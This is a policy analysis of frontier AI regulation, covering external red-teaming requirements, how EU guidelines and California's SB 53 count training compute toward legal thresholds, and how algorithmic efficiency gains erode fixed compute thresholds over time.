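Outside testing is common among the leading developers. OpenAI has used external red teams since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025). Frontier Model Forum (2025) argues that outside assessments can complement a company's own testing but not replace it, because internal teams know their systems best. The Forum is funded by industry and has a stake in the question, but its argument is sound, if incomplete. Feffer and colleagues warn that conflicting interests may keep an internal team from ever recommending that a release be blocked. An outside team may be more willing to recommend this but often has no power to enforce it.

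Independence also helps little if testers can't examine the model closely. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report that external evaluators often get limited model access, information and time. They criticise the Code for calling for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means, and propose a common way to describe levels of access. The Code lists some possibilities, such as access to a model's internal activations, its written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards, but providers need to offer these only "as appropriate".

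The Code also lets a provider do without outside evaluators if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that counts as a safe reference, or if it searches early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and fails to appoint anyone qualified. In the second case, the provider must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. That exception is reasonable where experts are scarce, but it gives a reluctant provider little incentive to search hard.

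### Would a stricter definition help?

Feffer and colleagues argue that treating red-teaming as an answer to every safety concern "verges on security theater", meaning it reassures people more than it protects them. This criticism is fair when the definition is as loose as the order's. Two companies could both truthfully report that they had done AI red-teaming, even if one paid crowdworkers to question a chatbot for 40 minutes each and the other gave biologists six months with an unprotected model.

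There are also strong reasons not to prescribe a fixed method. If a legislature had prescribed tests in 2023 for chatbots that only produce text, those tests would have missed much of what can go wrong when a model operates a computer. Developers could also prepare their models for a published test, so a good result would mainly reflect that preparation. The Code instead requires methods that are at least "state of the art", so its standard can rise without an amendment. However, a provider cannot be sure in advance which methods qualify.

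But this objection applies mainly to rules about the testing method. A legislature can require testers to be independent, to have enough time and to disclose what they examined without prescribing any prompts, and these requirements go out of date much more slowly. Feffer and colleagues suggest a similar approach in their list of questions for every exercise, such as which version of the model the team tested, what resources it had and who will see the report. Future of Life Institute (2025) compared external testing at eight developers, including OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek, with the Code's rules on evaluators and resources. Such a comparison would be nearly impossible with the order's definition because it contains almost no detail to compare against.

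How much the vagueness matters depends on the legal effect of red-teaming. Under the executive order, a weak test would have produced a weak report, but the government could have noticed this and asked for more. In Texas, a weak test can provide a complete defence. A minimum standard for the test and a duty to fix any problems found would do more good in Texas than a better definition of red-teaming.

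A pass mark is harder to write into law. Under the Code, each provider sets its own measurable levels of risk, mostly based on what the model can do, and must justify them and add a safety margin. It may release the model only if it judges the risk acceptable. Two providers could therefore get the same results from the same tests and reach opposite decisions while both following the Code.

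## Which computation counts towards the total?

In the EU and California, whether a developer has to test or report on a model usually depends on a compute total that the developer calculates itself. The threshold is a single number, but it is less clear which computation counts towards the total.

In a hypothetical case, a developer uses 7×10^25 operations for pretraining, 2×10^25 for reinforcement learning, and another 2×10^25 to have one of its other models write training text (synthetic data).

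| What the developer counts | Total | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 7×10^25 | No |
| Pretraining and reinforcement learning | 9×10^25 | No |
| Pretraining, reinforcement learning and synthetic data | 1.1×10^26 | Yes |

All three totals are above the European threshold of 10^25, but the same problem would arise in the EU if they were a tenth as large. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the developer would use the last total, as long as the synthetic data is not public. SB 53 counts reinforcement learning but does not mention synthetic data, so in California the developer could argue that it never trained a frontier model.

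### Two ways to estimate

An annex to the European Commission's guidelines describes two methods. The hardware-based one works from the machines:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the number of seconds they run, H their peak speed in operations per second, and U their utilisation, the share of that peak they reach. Chips fall short of their peak because they spend some time waiting for data or for other calculations to finish.

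Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, give typical values for each term. Heim is a co-author of this study, which the Commission's Joint Research Centre published. Meta used 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips for Llama 3.1 405B, and an H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. If such a cluster runs for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, at 40% utilisation, the total is

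16,384 × 7,776,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 5.1×10^25

Utilisation for language models is usually between 20% and 60%. The same run would total 2.5×10^25 FLOP at 20% and 7.6×10^25 FLOP at 60%, so a developer needs to measure utilisation rather than assume it.

The architecture-based method multiplies the number of passes through the model by the operations in each pass. For some large language models, this reduces to 6ND. The Commission considers a model large enough for this shortcut if it has far more parameters than a twelfth of the number of tokens it handles at once. This seems to be a mistake, because Kaplan and colleagues compared that twelfth with the model's width, which is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. With 131,000 tokens, a twelfth is about 11,000, and every modern language model has far more parameters than that. The error probably does little harm, since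 Erben and colleagues report that a detailed calculation for Llama 3.1 405B, including its training on long texts, gives 4.06×10^25 operations, compared with the shortcut's 3.8×10^25.

The two methods can differ by much more. For 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough information to use both, Erben and colleagues found that the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They prefer the hardware method for regulators because it is simple and reveals less about a model's design. But it cannot separate two processes that share a chip, so it works poorly if the law counts only one of them. The Commission's list of exclusions therefore makes the architecture method more useful than it would be under a rule that counted everything.

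Providers may use any method if, in their best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. The April draft, the European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025), had accepted only approximations that changed the result by less than 5%. The wider margin is realistic for an estimate made before training, but it allows a provider to report 8×10^24 for a model whose true total is 1.04×10^25. Providers must also report two significant figures, which is rather precise when the true total behind a reported 2.3×10^25 could be anywhere from 1.6×10^25 to 3.0×10^25. SB 53's definition does not include a margin of error.

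### What the rules include

For the 10^23 threshold, the Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. For the 10^25 threshold, it counts everything that contributes to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions. The table compares this broader total with the one in California's SB 53, as enacted.

| Item | EU guidelines, 10^25 threshold | SB 53 |
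|---|---|---|
| Updates during reinforcement learning | Count | Count |
| Answers generated for reinforcement learning | Count under the general rule | Silent, but probably count |
| Synthetic data | Counts, unless publicly accessible | Silent |
| Failed experiments | Do not count if only people learned from them | Silent |
| Merged models | Compute for all the combined weights counts | Silent, unless merging is a "material modification" |
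| Inactive parameters | Add nothing, as they perform no operations | Add nothing, for the same reason |
| Low-precision arithmetic | Counts in full | Counts in full on a plain reading |
| Another company's earlier training | Counts if the provider builds its weights into a new model | Counts towards the model's total |

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, because it needs only a forward pass, while training on it takes six. If the developer trains once on every answer, generating the answers adds a third to the computation used for training. If the developer trains on only one answer in ten, generation uses 20 operations per parameter for every six used in training, so counting only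 the updates would leave out more than three-quarters of the computation.

The proportion can be far higher. Erben and colleagues cite AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. Choosing a move took about 5.4×10^13 operations, some 500 times more than the roughly 10^11 needed to train on it. They would count both towards the total, since the moves depended on the program's current state and would have been much less useful for training a different program.

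The guidelines do not name these generated answers, but the answers plainly contribute to a model's capabilities. SB 53 counts "computing for" reinforcement learning, and it would be odd to leave out the computation that generates the answers the method learns from. The Commission excludes the training of reward models, which score the answers, but does not specify whether running them counts. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with policy staff from Google DeepMind, criticises such omissions. It notes that OpenAI researchers gave their reward models and a "universal verifier" much of the credit for a gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

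These details mattered little when the EU drafted the AI Act, because pretraining then took 90% to 99% of the total. Post-training already made up roughly 20% of the compute used for DeepSeek's R1, according to Erben and colleagues. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the compute used to train models to reason was growing about tenfold every three to five months, and thought this training might soon be the largest part of the total.

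If a developer generates 100 synthetic samples and trains on the best ten, the Commission counts the operations used to generate all 100, because the developer could not have found the ten without them. This probably adds a modest amount to most models' totals. Epoch AI estimates the addition at about 25% of pretraining compute for Microsoft's phi-4, which it calls a relatively extreme case.

Erben and colleagues recommended leaving the compute used to generate synthetic data out of the total. They argued that anyone can reuse the data to train another model, and that an auditor may be unable to tell which text came from a model, let alone which model. They also wanted companies that buy such data to be treated the same as companies that make it. These are good practical reasons, but a recital of the AI Act expressly lists synthetic data generation as part of cumulative compute, and the Commission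 followed the recital.

It made an exception for publicly accessible synthetic data, because a provider may not be able to distinguish it from other public text. That reason does not apply to a company that generated and published the data itself. On a literal reading, the developer in the opening example could reduce its total from 1.1×10^26 to 9×10^25 by putting its synthetic data online.

A company that buys private synthetic data may not know how large the seller's model was or how many samples the seller discarded. The April draft expressly allowed reasonable estimates in this case. The final guidelines contain only the general 30% margin, which could be hard to meet.

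In California, the total covers the "original training run" and later modifications. Generating the training text happens before the run and is arguably a separate activity, like collecting web pages. But a court could decide that the model "was trained using" the computation that generated the text. The statute's wording slightly favors the first reading, but a developer whose other training used 9×10^25 operations could not safely rely on it.

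**Discarded runs and experiments.** A laboratory may train dozens of small models to choose the settings for a large one. The Commission excludes this compute if it improves the final model only through "lessons learnt by humans". The April draft had excluded everything before the large pretraining run. The final rule instead depends on how the work contributed to the model, so an early experiment counts if its weights end up in the final model.

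Neither the guidelines nor SB 53 addresses computation that is discarded during a run. Training commonly becomes unstable, and engineers may then go back to a saved copy from a few days earlier and continue from there. The discarded days contribute nothing to the final weights, so the Commission's general rule suggests leaving them out, but the hardware method includes them unless someone subtracts the time.

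Developers also save memory by recomputing some intermediate results from the forward pass during the backward pass, instead of storing them all. This doesn't change what the model learns, but repeating the whole forward pass adds two operations per parameter per token to the usual six. A training run of 8×10^25 operations by the 6ND formula would then perform about 1.07×10^26. The Commission excludes the repeated work, but SB 53 has no such exclusion, so on a literal reading this model would be a frontier model in California.

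Developers sometimes merge several models by averaging their weights, to combine the models' strengths. The Commission adds up the compute that went into all of them, but does not explain how to count pretraining that they share. Suppose a provider pretrains a model with 8×10^24 operations, makes two specialised versions with 5×10^23 each, and merges them. The total is 9×10^24 if the pretraining counts once and 1.7×10^25 if it counts twice. Counting it once, as Erben and colleagues recommend, is surely right, since the provider performed those operations only once.

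They are more lenient about a model assembled from existing ones as a mixture of experts. If a developer combines ten models trained with 10^25 operations each, the total is 10^26 under the Commission's rule. They would count only the largest model's compute, 10^25 operations, because the combined model is unlikely to be ten times as capable as each original. They concede that a developer could use their rule to hide compute.

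**Models with only some parameters active.** Suppose a mixture-of-experts model has a trillion parameters, uses 50 billion of them for each token, and is trained on 30 trillion tokens. The formula gives 9×10^24 operations if it counts only the active parameters, which is below both thresholds, and 1.8×10^26 if it counts all of them, which is above both. The first figure is the right one in both jurisdictions because it describes operations that took place. The April draft spelled this out. The final guidelines instead define the formula with the "total number of model parameters" and limit it to dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. A reader who misses the word "dense" could overestimate this model's compute by a factor of 20.

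**Low-precision arithmetic.** An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. If the cluster in the earlier calculation trained with 8-bit numbers for the same 90 days at the same utilisation, it would perform about 1.02×10^26 operations instead of 5.1×10^25, and its model would exceed the Californian threshold. Counting 8-bit and 16-bit operations equally seems unfair if the threshold is a proxy for money or electricity, but makes more sense if it is a proxy for capability, because models trained with the same number of operations differ only slightly in quality at the two precisions, according to Erben and colleagues.

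Their approach is harder to defend for experimental networks that replace most multiplications with much simpler steps. They suggest that the 6 in 6ND might fall to as little as 0.16 for these networks, so a run of 10^26 operations would count as less than 3×10^24. But they derived that figure from the energy each step uses, not the number of steps, and it conflicts with their own advice to count all operations equally. The Commission also requires equal counting "independently of floating-point precision", but it doesn't mention integers. SB 53 explicitly includes integer operations.

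**Another company's compute.** A developer that starts from published weights benefits from training that another company did. The Commission includes that earlier compute in the new model's total if the developer builds the weights into its own model. If a company modifies an existing model, the one-third rule first determines whether it is a provider. SB 53 also counts the earlier training towards the model's total, though probably not towards making the second company a frontier developer. In either case, the second company has no records from the first company's machines, so it has to rely on whatever the first company published about the model's size and data.

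### Proposals for a standard

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that compute is difficult to audit without an equivalent of the shared accounting principles that let outsiders compare companies.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute (2024) is the closest thing to an industry standard. The Forum recommends counting every operation equally, leaving out repeated calculations and discarded branches, and accepting approximations that together change the total by less than 5%. Models that a developer joins and then trains further would count as one model, while a chatbot and a safety filter that were never trained together would count as two, even if customers always use them together. The Forum also wants developers to report only the best version of each foundation model in any six-month period.

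Most of these choices reduce either the total or the paperwork for the companies that fund the Forum, but that alone does not make them wrong. Erben and colleagues reached the same conclusions on repeated precision questions and discarded branches, and the Commission adopted several of them. The brief gives no rule for synthetic data or for answers generated during reinforcement learning, which are now among the items most likely to change the result.

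Erben and colleagues take the opposite approach and include a technique unless there is a clear reason to leave it out. Under their test, computation counts if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training material that depends on the model's current state. Unlike a fixed list, this test can deal with methods that nobody has invented yet.

The study also recommends that developers use both estimation methods and average the results, but its main text specifies the geometric mean and its annex the harmonic mean. The harmonic mean is always lower when the estimates differ. For estimates of 8.5×10^25 and 1.19×10^26, the geometric mean is 1.006×10^26 and the harmonic mean is 9.92×10^25, so the choice of mean would decide whether the model was above the American threshold.

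Erben and colleagues also propose that developers should not need to track minor techniques in detail if these make up less than 20% of the total. They argue that the resulting errors hardly matter because thresholds are meant to separate models that differ tenfold. This fairly describes what compute can measure, but a legal duty begins at one exact point, and a developer close to it has a strong reason to choose whichever permitted method gives the lower figure. A wide margin does less harm if regulators also require all developers to count the same kinds of computation.

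### Estimates from outside

Many developers do not publish their training compute, so public lists of the largest models often depend on estimates. Researchers make these estimates with the same two methods, filling the gaps with reported chip counts, typical training times or guesses about a model's size.

Erben and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100 chips, each with a peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second, and note that large training runs usually last two to four months. With 60 days and 20% utilisation, the total is about 8×10^24 operations. With 120 days and 60% utilisation, it is about 4.9×10^25. The EU threshold lies between these totals, so the number of chips alone is not enough to tell whether GPT-4 exceeded it. Researchers can narrow the range with a second estimate based on the model's likely size and training data. Earlier work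 that Erben and colleagues cite found that the two methods usually agree and differ by at most a factor of two, even when some of the inputs are guesses.

Estimates accurate to within a factor of two can show that one model took a hundred times as much compute as another, but they can't establish whether a model estimated at 7×10^25 is above or below a threshold of 10^26. Both methods can also agree and still be wrong, for instance if they rely on the same wrong assumption about the length of training.

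Epoch AI's figures also differ from the European legal total in what they count. They include pretraining and post-training compute but not compute for synthetic data. For the developer in the opening example, a perfect estimate by Epoch's method would be 9×10^25, while the Commission's rules would give 1.1×10^26. Epoch's estimates for reasoning models are even less certain. It described its figures for OpenAI's o1 as best guesses, and was not sure that o1 was built on GPT-4o, the model it used for comparison.

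### Operations and operations per second

Legal commentary often gets the unit wrong. Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* describes training compute as the cumulative number of floating-point operations "per second", and a California Assembly committee made the same mistake in its analysis of SB 53. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) correctly refers to operations but abbreviates them as "FLOPS", which engineers normally use for operations per second.

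The European threshold for general-purpose models is a total of 10^23 floating-point operations. If it were a rate per second, a developer would need about a hundred million H100 chips running at full speed to reach it, and the law would cover nobody. A lawyer who knows the field will see that it cannot be a rate, but a small company reading a summary that presents it as one might compare 10^23 with the speed on its chips' data sheet and wrongly conclude that the rules do not apply to it.

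## How fast does algorithmic progress wear down a fixed threshold?

The set of models that a fixed threshold covers would change even if every developer counted operations the same way. Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods and data that give the same capability for fewer operations, lets capable models stay below the threshold, while larger training runs put more models above it. How much this matters depends on how fast each trend moves.

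### Effective compute and the erosion formula

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since a chosen reference date. If efficiency grows g-fold a year, a training run of C operations that takes place t years after the reference date has an effective compute of

E = C × g^t

Suppose algorithmic efficiency triples every year. A model trained with 2×10^25 operations two years after the reference date then has an effective compute of 1.8×10^26, so it should be about as capable as a model trained with 1.8×10^26 operations using methods from the reference date. If a law sets a threshold of 10^26 raw operations, only the second model exceeds it.

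The same relationship tells us how long it takes for a capability to become k times cheaper. A capability that first took C operations takes C/g^t after t years, which is k times less when g^t = k. Taking logarithms gives

t = ln k / ln g

| Efficiency gain per year | Time until a tenth of the compute is enough | Time until a hundredth is enough | Compute needed after one year for what first took 10^26 |
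|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 3.3×10^25 |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 2 years | 10^25 |
| 16-fold | 10 months | 20 months | 6.3×10^24 |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 13.5 months | 1.7×10^24 |

The compute needed for an ability that first required 10^26 operations falls to the European threshold of 10^25 in about two years at the slowest of these rates and in seven months at the fastest.

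The formula assumes that g stays constant, and the highest rates become implausible over longer periods. The 10^26 threshold dates from October 2023, just over three years ago. If efficiency had tripled every year since then, about 3.3×10^24 operations would now be enough to match a model trained with 10^26 operations at that time. If it had grown 60-fold a year, the figure would be 3×10^20, close to what the smallest GPT-3 model took to train. The 60-fold rate must therefore describe something narrower than a steady trend.

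### Where the estimates come from

The usual baseline for algorithmic progress is a threefold gain in compute efficiency a year. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. The paper starts with a scaling law in which loss depends on the numbers of parameters and training tokens, assumes that each parameter and token becomes worth exponentially more every year, and estimates the rate from the data. The pretraining compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14 months), which is a 2.8-fold gain a year (1.8 to 5.3).

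Anson Ho, the paper's lead author, has since become less confident in it. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 opinion piece, he uses updated data to give a much wider interval, from 1.5-fold to 64-fold. He also points out that his model assumed all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false. Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could therefore be up to nine times slower, and Ho calls this argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

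Most of the later estimates are higher. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Scher, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studied models released between 2023 and 2025. He measured capability with an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each of a series of scores on the index, he took the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model and fitted a line to them to estimate how fast the minimum compute fell. The median rate was 16-fold a year. An average using weights he chose himself was 57-fold a year, which he rounded to 60. His overall estimate is 20-fold a year.

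As a check, he compared two models that Alibaba released about seven and a half months apart. The later one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, took roughly a tenth of the training compute of Qwen2.5-72B and did better on benchmarks. That is a rate of about 40-fold a year by the erosion formula. But the later model writes much longer answers and costs more to use, so inference takes back some of the compute saved in training.

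Ho's article also cites two estimates from 2025, one by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker and one by Ho and other colleagues. His best guess, which includes post-training, is tenfold a year, though he says he might give a different figure on another day.

| Estimate | Basis | Gain per year | Stated uncertainty | Time until 10 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | Statistical model of pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 (95%, updated) | 2.1 years |
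| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Statistical model, mostly of pretraining | 3-fold | 2 to 40 (95%) | 2.1 years |
| Ho and other colleagues, 2025 | Statistical model, mostly of pretraining | 6-fold | 2 to 50 (95%, across model families) | 1.3 years |
| Scher, 2025 | Cheapest models at each benchmark score, 2023–2025 | 16-fold to 60-fold | 2 to 200 (80%, around 20-fold) | 7 to 10 months |
| Ho, 2026 | Personal judgement, including post-training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 (80%) | 1 year |

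*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, gives the range of published estimates of algorithmic progress as threefold to 60-fold. These are central estimates, so the full uncertainty extends further in both directions. A legislator can reasonably conclude from this evidence that a 10^26 threshold loses much of its original meaning within a few years, but can't tell whether that takes one year or three.

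### Why the estimates differ

Estimates disagree partly because researchers choose different capabilities as the target. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains how this affects an early study of image recognition by Hernandez and Brown, who found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 program, had fallen 44-fold by 2019. An old method can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so the new method seems only slightly better. But the old method might need an enormous amount of compute to reach a hard target, or never reach it, so the measured gain can be almost any size.

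Scher's results vary in this way. With his preferred data, the compute needed fell about twofold a year on the slowest line and about 30,000-fold on the fastest. The first model on the fastest line was xAI's Grok 3, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same band of scores about a week later with much less compute. Anthropic already had more efficient methods, but the calculation counts this difference between two companies as progress made in that week. The result is even more extreme for GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. If that rate continued for a year, the gain would be 244 million-fold.

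A critic in the article's comments argued that the results depended on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which both used a lot of compute for their ability. Scher removed them and still got a median of 16-fold and a weighted average of 44-fold, and the critic withdrew the claim. Other objections remain, including that developers increasingly tune their models for benchmarks. The two ended up with fairly close forecasts for the year to September 2026. Scher forecast a 20-fold fall in the compute needed for one particular score, and the critic forecast a fall of about 13-fold.

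The estimates also cover different things. The 2024 study measured how well models predict text after pretraining, while Scher measured finished products, which benefit from post-training and from data written by stronger models. Ho thinks better data accounts for most recent gains. He compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. Tenfold progress a year would make DeepSeek-V3's methods about a million times more efficient, yet its architecture is not that different. Developers have, however, replaced raw web pages with filtered and often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they want models to do.

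Scher's measure is closer to the right one for a legal threshold. It tracks what he calls "catch-up" progress, meaning how quickly others can reach an existing capability with less compute. This includes gains that are possible only because a stronger model already exists, such as those from distillation. A study of how fast the best models improve should exclude these gains, but a regulator needs to count them to know which capabilities are available below the threshold.

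In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that AI was getting 13 times cheaper each year. That figure is for the price of using a model, which also depends on the cost of chips, so it can't replace g in the formula.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

The estimates so far treat efficiency as a single multiplier that applies equally to small and large models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They compared a modern transformer with an LSTM, the standard type of network for language before the transformer, and undid individual improvements to measure how much each had contributed.

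Most individual improvements raised compute efficiency less than twofold. Combined with the switch from the LSTM to the transformer, they raised it 7.9-fold for a small model, much less than the 21.7-fold product of the separate gains. But the transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run. It needed about eight times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy loss target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one.

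The researchers then extended these curves to about 1.3×10^22 operations, a typical compute budget for notable models in 2023. At that scale, the switch to transformers improved efficiency 352-fold, Chinchilla's better division of compute between parameters and data 3.7-fold, and everything else they included 2.6-fold. Multiplied together, these gains come to roughly 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year. For a developer with only 10^16 operations, they put the total at perhaps 20-fold, less than the gain from better hardware over ten years.

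Ho notes that these figures are extrapolated across roughly five orders of magnitude of compute. The largest models in the experiments had about 29 million parameters. Over that range, a small change in the slope makes a large difference to the total, and the conference abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives the total as 6,930-fold, twice the latest figure. The study also ends in 2023 and leaves out post-training. It is good evidence that some gains grow with scale, but weak evidence for any particular rate at 10^26 operations.

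If gains do grow with scale, higher thresholds wear down faster. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. A mixture-of-experts design might reduce the compute needed for one capability from 10^25 operations to 2.5×10^24, a factor of 4, but reduce it for another only from 10^20 to about 9×10^19, a factor of 1.1. On this pattern, the American threshold of 10^26 would wear down faster than the EU's threshold of 10^23 for general-purpose models.

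Davidson asks whether AI could rapidly improve itself, but his account of measurement also matters for thresholds. In another invented example, a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3×10^25 in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the better model, so the gain appears to be about threefold. If the company instead used the 2026 methods with only 10^25 operations, the 2025 methods could match the resulting model with 2.5×10^25, a 2.5-fold gain.

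The second figure is better for judging an old threshold, which was set with a certain level of ability in mind and erodes as that level takes less compute to reach. Estimates from ever larger models may therefore overstate the erosion somewhat, while experiments on tiny models understate it. Davidson expects the bias to be small in the companies' own figures, because he thinks they measure progress every few months, and compute does not grow much in that time.

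The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models, whose efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at twofold. A legislature that adopted a 10^26 threshold in 2025 should care about improvements on 2025 methods, and a rate measured against the networks of 2012 could mislead it.

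Gundlach and colleagues think limits on large training runs could slow the erosion of a fixed threshold, since some algorithmic gains appear only when developers scale up. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, is more doubtful. He listed 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used in the research that introduced each one. About half would have been possible with no more compute than GPT-2 took to train. The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4×10^19 operations, 2.5 million times less than the American threshold of 10^26. He did not count failed attempts or later tests at full scale, so the total compute was higher, but reporting laws based on that threshold would not have covered any of this early research.

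### More models cross the line each year

Developers keep using more compute even as the compute needed for a given ability falls. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses a growth rate of 4.6-fold a year for the compute in the largest training runs. With this rate in place of efficiency growth, the erosion formula gives a tenfold increase in about a year and a half, so the largest run then will use ten times as much compute as today's largest.

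More recent figures for spending and capacity also suggest that many more companies will be able to reach 10^26 operations. In November 2026, Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Computing capacity added worldwide was doubling every nine months, according to its *Data Insights*. Much of this capacity runs finished models, so these are not growth rates for training runs.

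The number of models above the EU's lower threshold of 10^23 operations has grown quickly. In 2017, there were only two. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) counted 32 by 2022 and 127 by 2024, plus another 94 that probably exceeded the threshold. By May 2025, Epoch knew of at least 324.

One forecast puts 165 models above 10^25 operations and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. It uses Epoch's data on notable models to project how future models will be distributed by compute, then counts those above each threshold. It assumes that the gap between the largest models and the rest will continue to follow a recognisable pattern.

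Epoch's own forecast of May 2025 works similarly, but estimates the size of the largest training run from investment, hardware prices and training length. It also projects how many notable models developers will release and how many will come close to the largest in size. It then samples models from the resulting distribution and counts those above the threshold.

| Notable models above 10^26 | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
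|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2027 | About 10 | About 30 | About 80 |
| Start of 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

A smooth curve between Epoch's two median figures gives about 120 models at the end of 2028, about 50% more than the other forecast's 81. That difference is modest compared with the gap between Epoch's own scenarios, which depends mainly on how much companies invest and how many can keep up with the leader.

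Both forecasts count models somewhat differently than a regulator would. Epoch includes only notable models, and it counts a base model and everything later trained from it as one, so DeepSeek-V3 and R1 count once. Almost all models trained with the most compute are notable, but many smaller ones are excluded. Only 156 of the 324 models above 10^23 operations met Epoch's criteria. As the largest training runs move further above 10^26 operations, the forecasts are likely to miss more of the models that the law covers.

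The forecasts are also hard to check against actual releases. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 operations has 33 entries, the newest from mid-2025, and Epoch could not rule out another 22. To reach 165 by the end of 2028, developers would have to add about 38 a year from mid-2025, compared with roughly 14 a year since GPT-4. Only two models on the list have estimates above 10^26: Grok 3, at 4.6×10^26, and Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5×10^26.

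Epoch estimated the training compute of some models on the list from their benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Gemini 1.5 Pro, listed at 1.6×10^25 FLOP, could therefore have been below the European threshold. The method also gets harder to use as efficiency improves, because models can reach the same score with less compute.

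### Too wide and too narrow at once

The Center for Data Innovation argues that a fixed threshold will impose compliance costs on developers of harmless models and still miss some dangerous ones. The table illustrates this with a hypothetical law that sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, the size of the largest training run at the time. It assumes that the largest runs grow 4.6-fold and efficiency triples each year.

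| Years after the law | Largest training run | Compute needed to match the original 10^26 model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 4.6×10^26 | 3.3×10^25 |
| 2 | 2.1×10^27 | 1.1×10^25 |
| 3 | 9.7×10^27 | 3.7×10^24 |

After two years, a model trained with 5×10^25 operations should be much more capable than the one the legislature originally had in mind, but the law does not cover it. The law does cover a model trained with 1.1×10^26 operations, although the largest run is about 20 times bigger.

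Whether the first result is a mistake depends on the purpose of the law. If the law is meant to cover the frontier in the researchers' sense, the threshold now covers too many models. If it is meant to cover a fixed level of danger, the newly covered model is at least as worrying as the original one, because better methods have made it more capable. Covering it is then a mistake only if the original level turned out to be harmless or society has since learned to cope with it. Missing the second model is a problem for a law aimed at a fixed level of danger, but not for one aimed only at the frontier.

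But developers also differ in efficiency, so a threshold can be too wide and too narrow at once for either purpose. Llama 3.1 405B, from July 2024, took 3.8×10^25 operations to train and scored between 25 and 30 on the index that Scher used. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, from September 2025, scored 65.9, and Epoch estimates that it took 3.8×10^24 operations, a tenth as many. The European compute threshold covers Llama but not the stronger DeepSeek model. Raising it to 5×10^25 would exclude both, and lowering it to 3×10^24 would cover both, along with many weaker models.

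### Do the most capable models stay above the line?

The companies with the most compute can use better methods too. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes between an access effect, where greater efficiency lets more developers afford a given level of performance, and a performance effect, where every developer gets better performance for the same investment. In its example, a large investor is the first to reach a certain capability. By the time a developer with a moderate budget reaches it, the large investor has reached a more advanced one.

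This suggests a defence of fixed thresholds. A new dangerous ability should first appear in a model that took a great deal of compute, so the law will cover that model. Regulators can then study the ability and prepare before developers below the threshold can achieve it.

The erosion formula gives the length of this warning period. If a company first reaches an ability with 10^27 operations, others can reach it with less than the threshold of 10^26 after 2.1 years if algorithms improve threefold a year, or after seven months if they improve 60-fold. If the first model took only 1.2×10^26 operations, the warning lasts about two months at the slower rate and two weeks at the faster one. The defence therefore works best when the leaders are far above the threshold.

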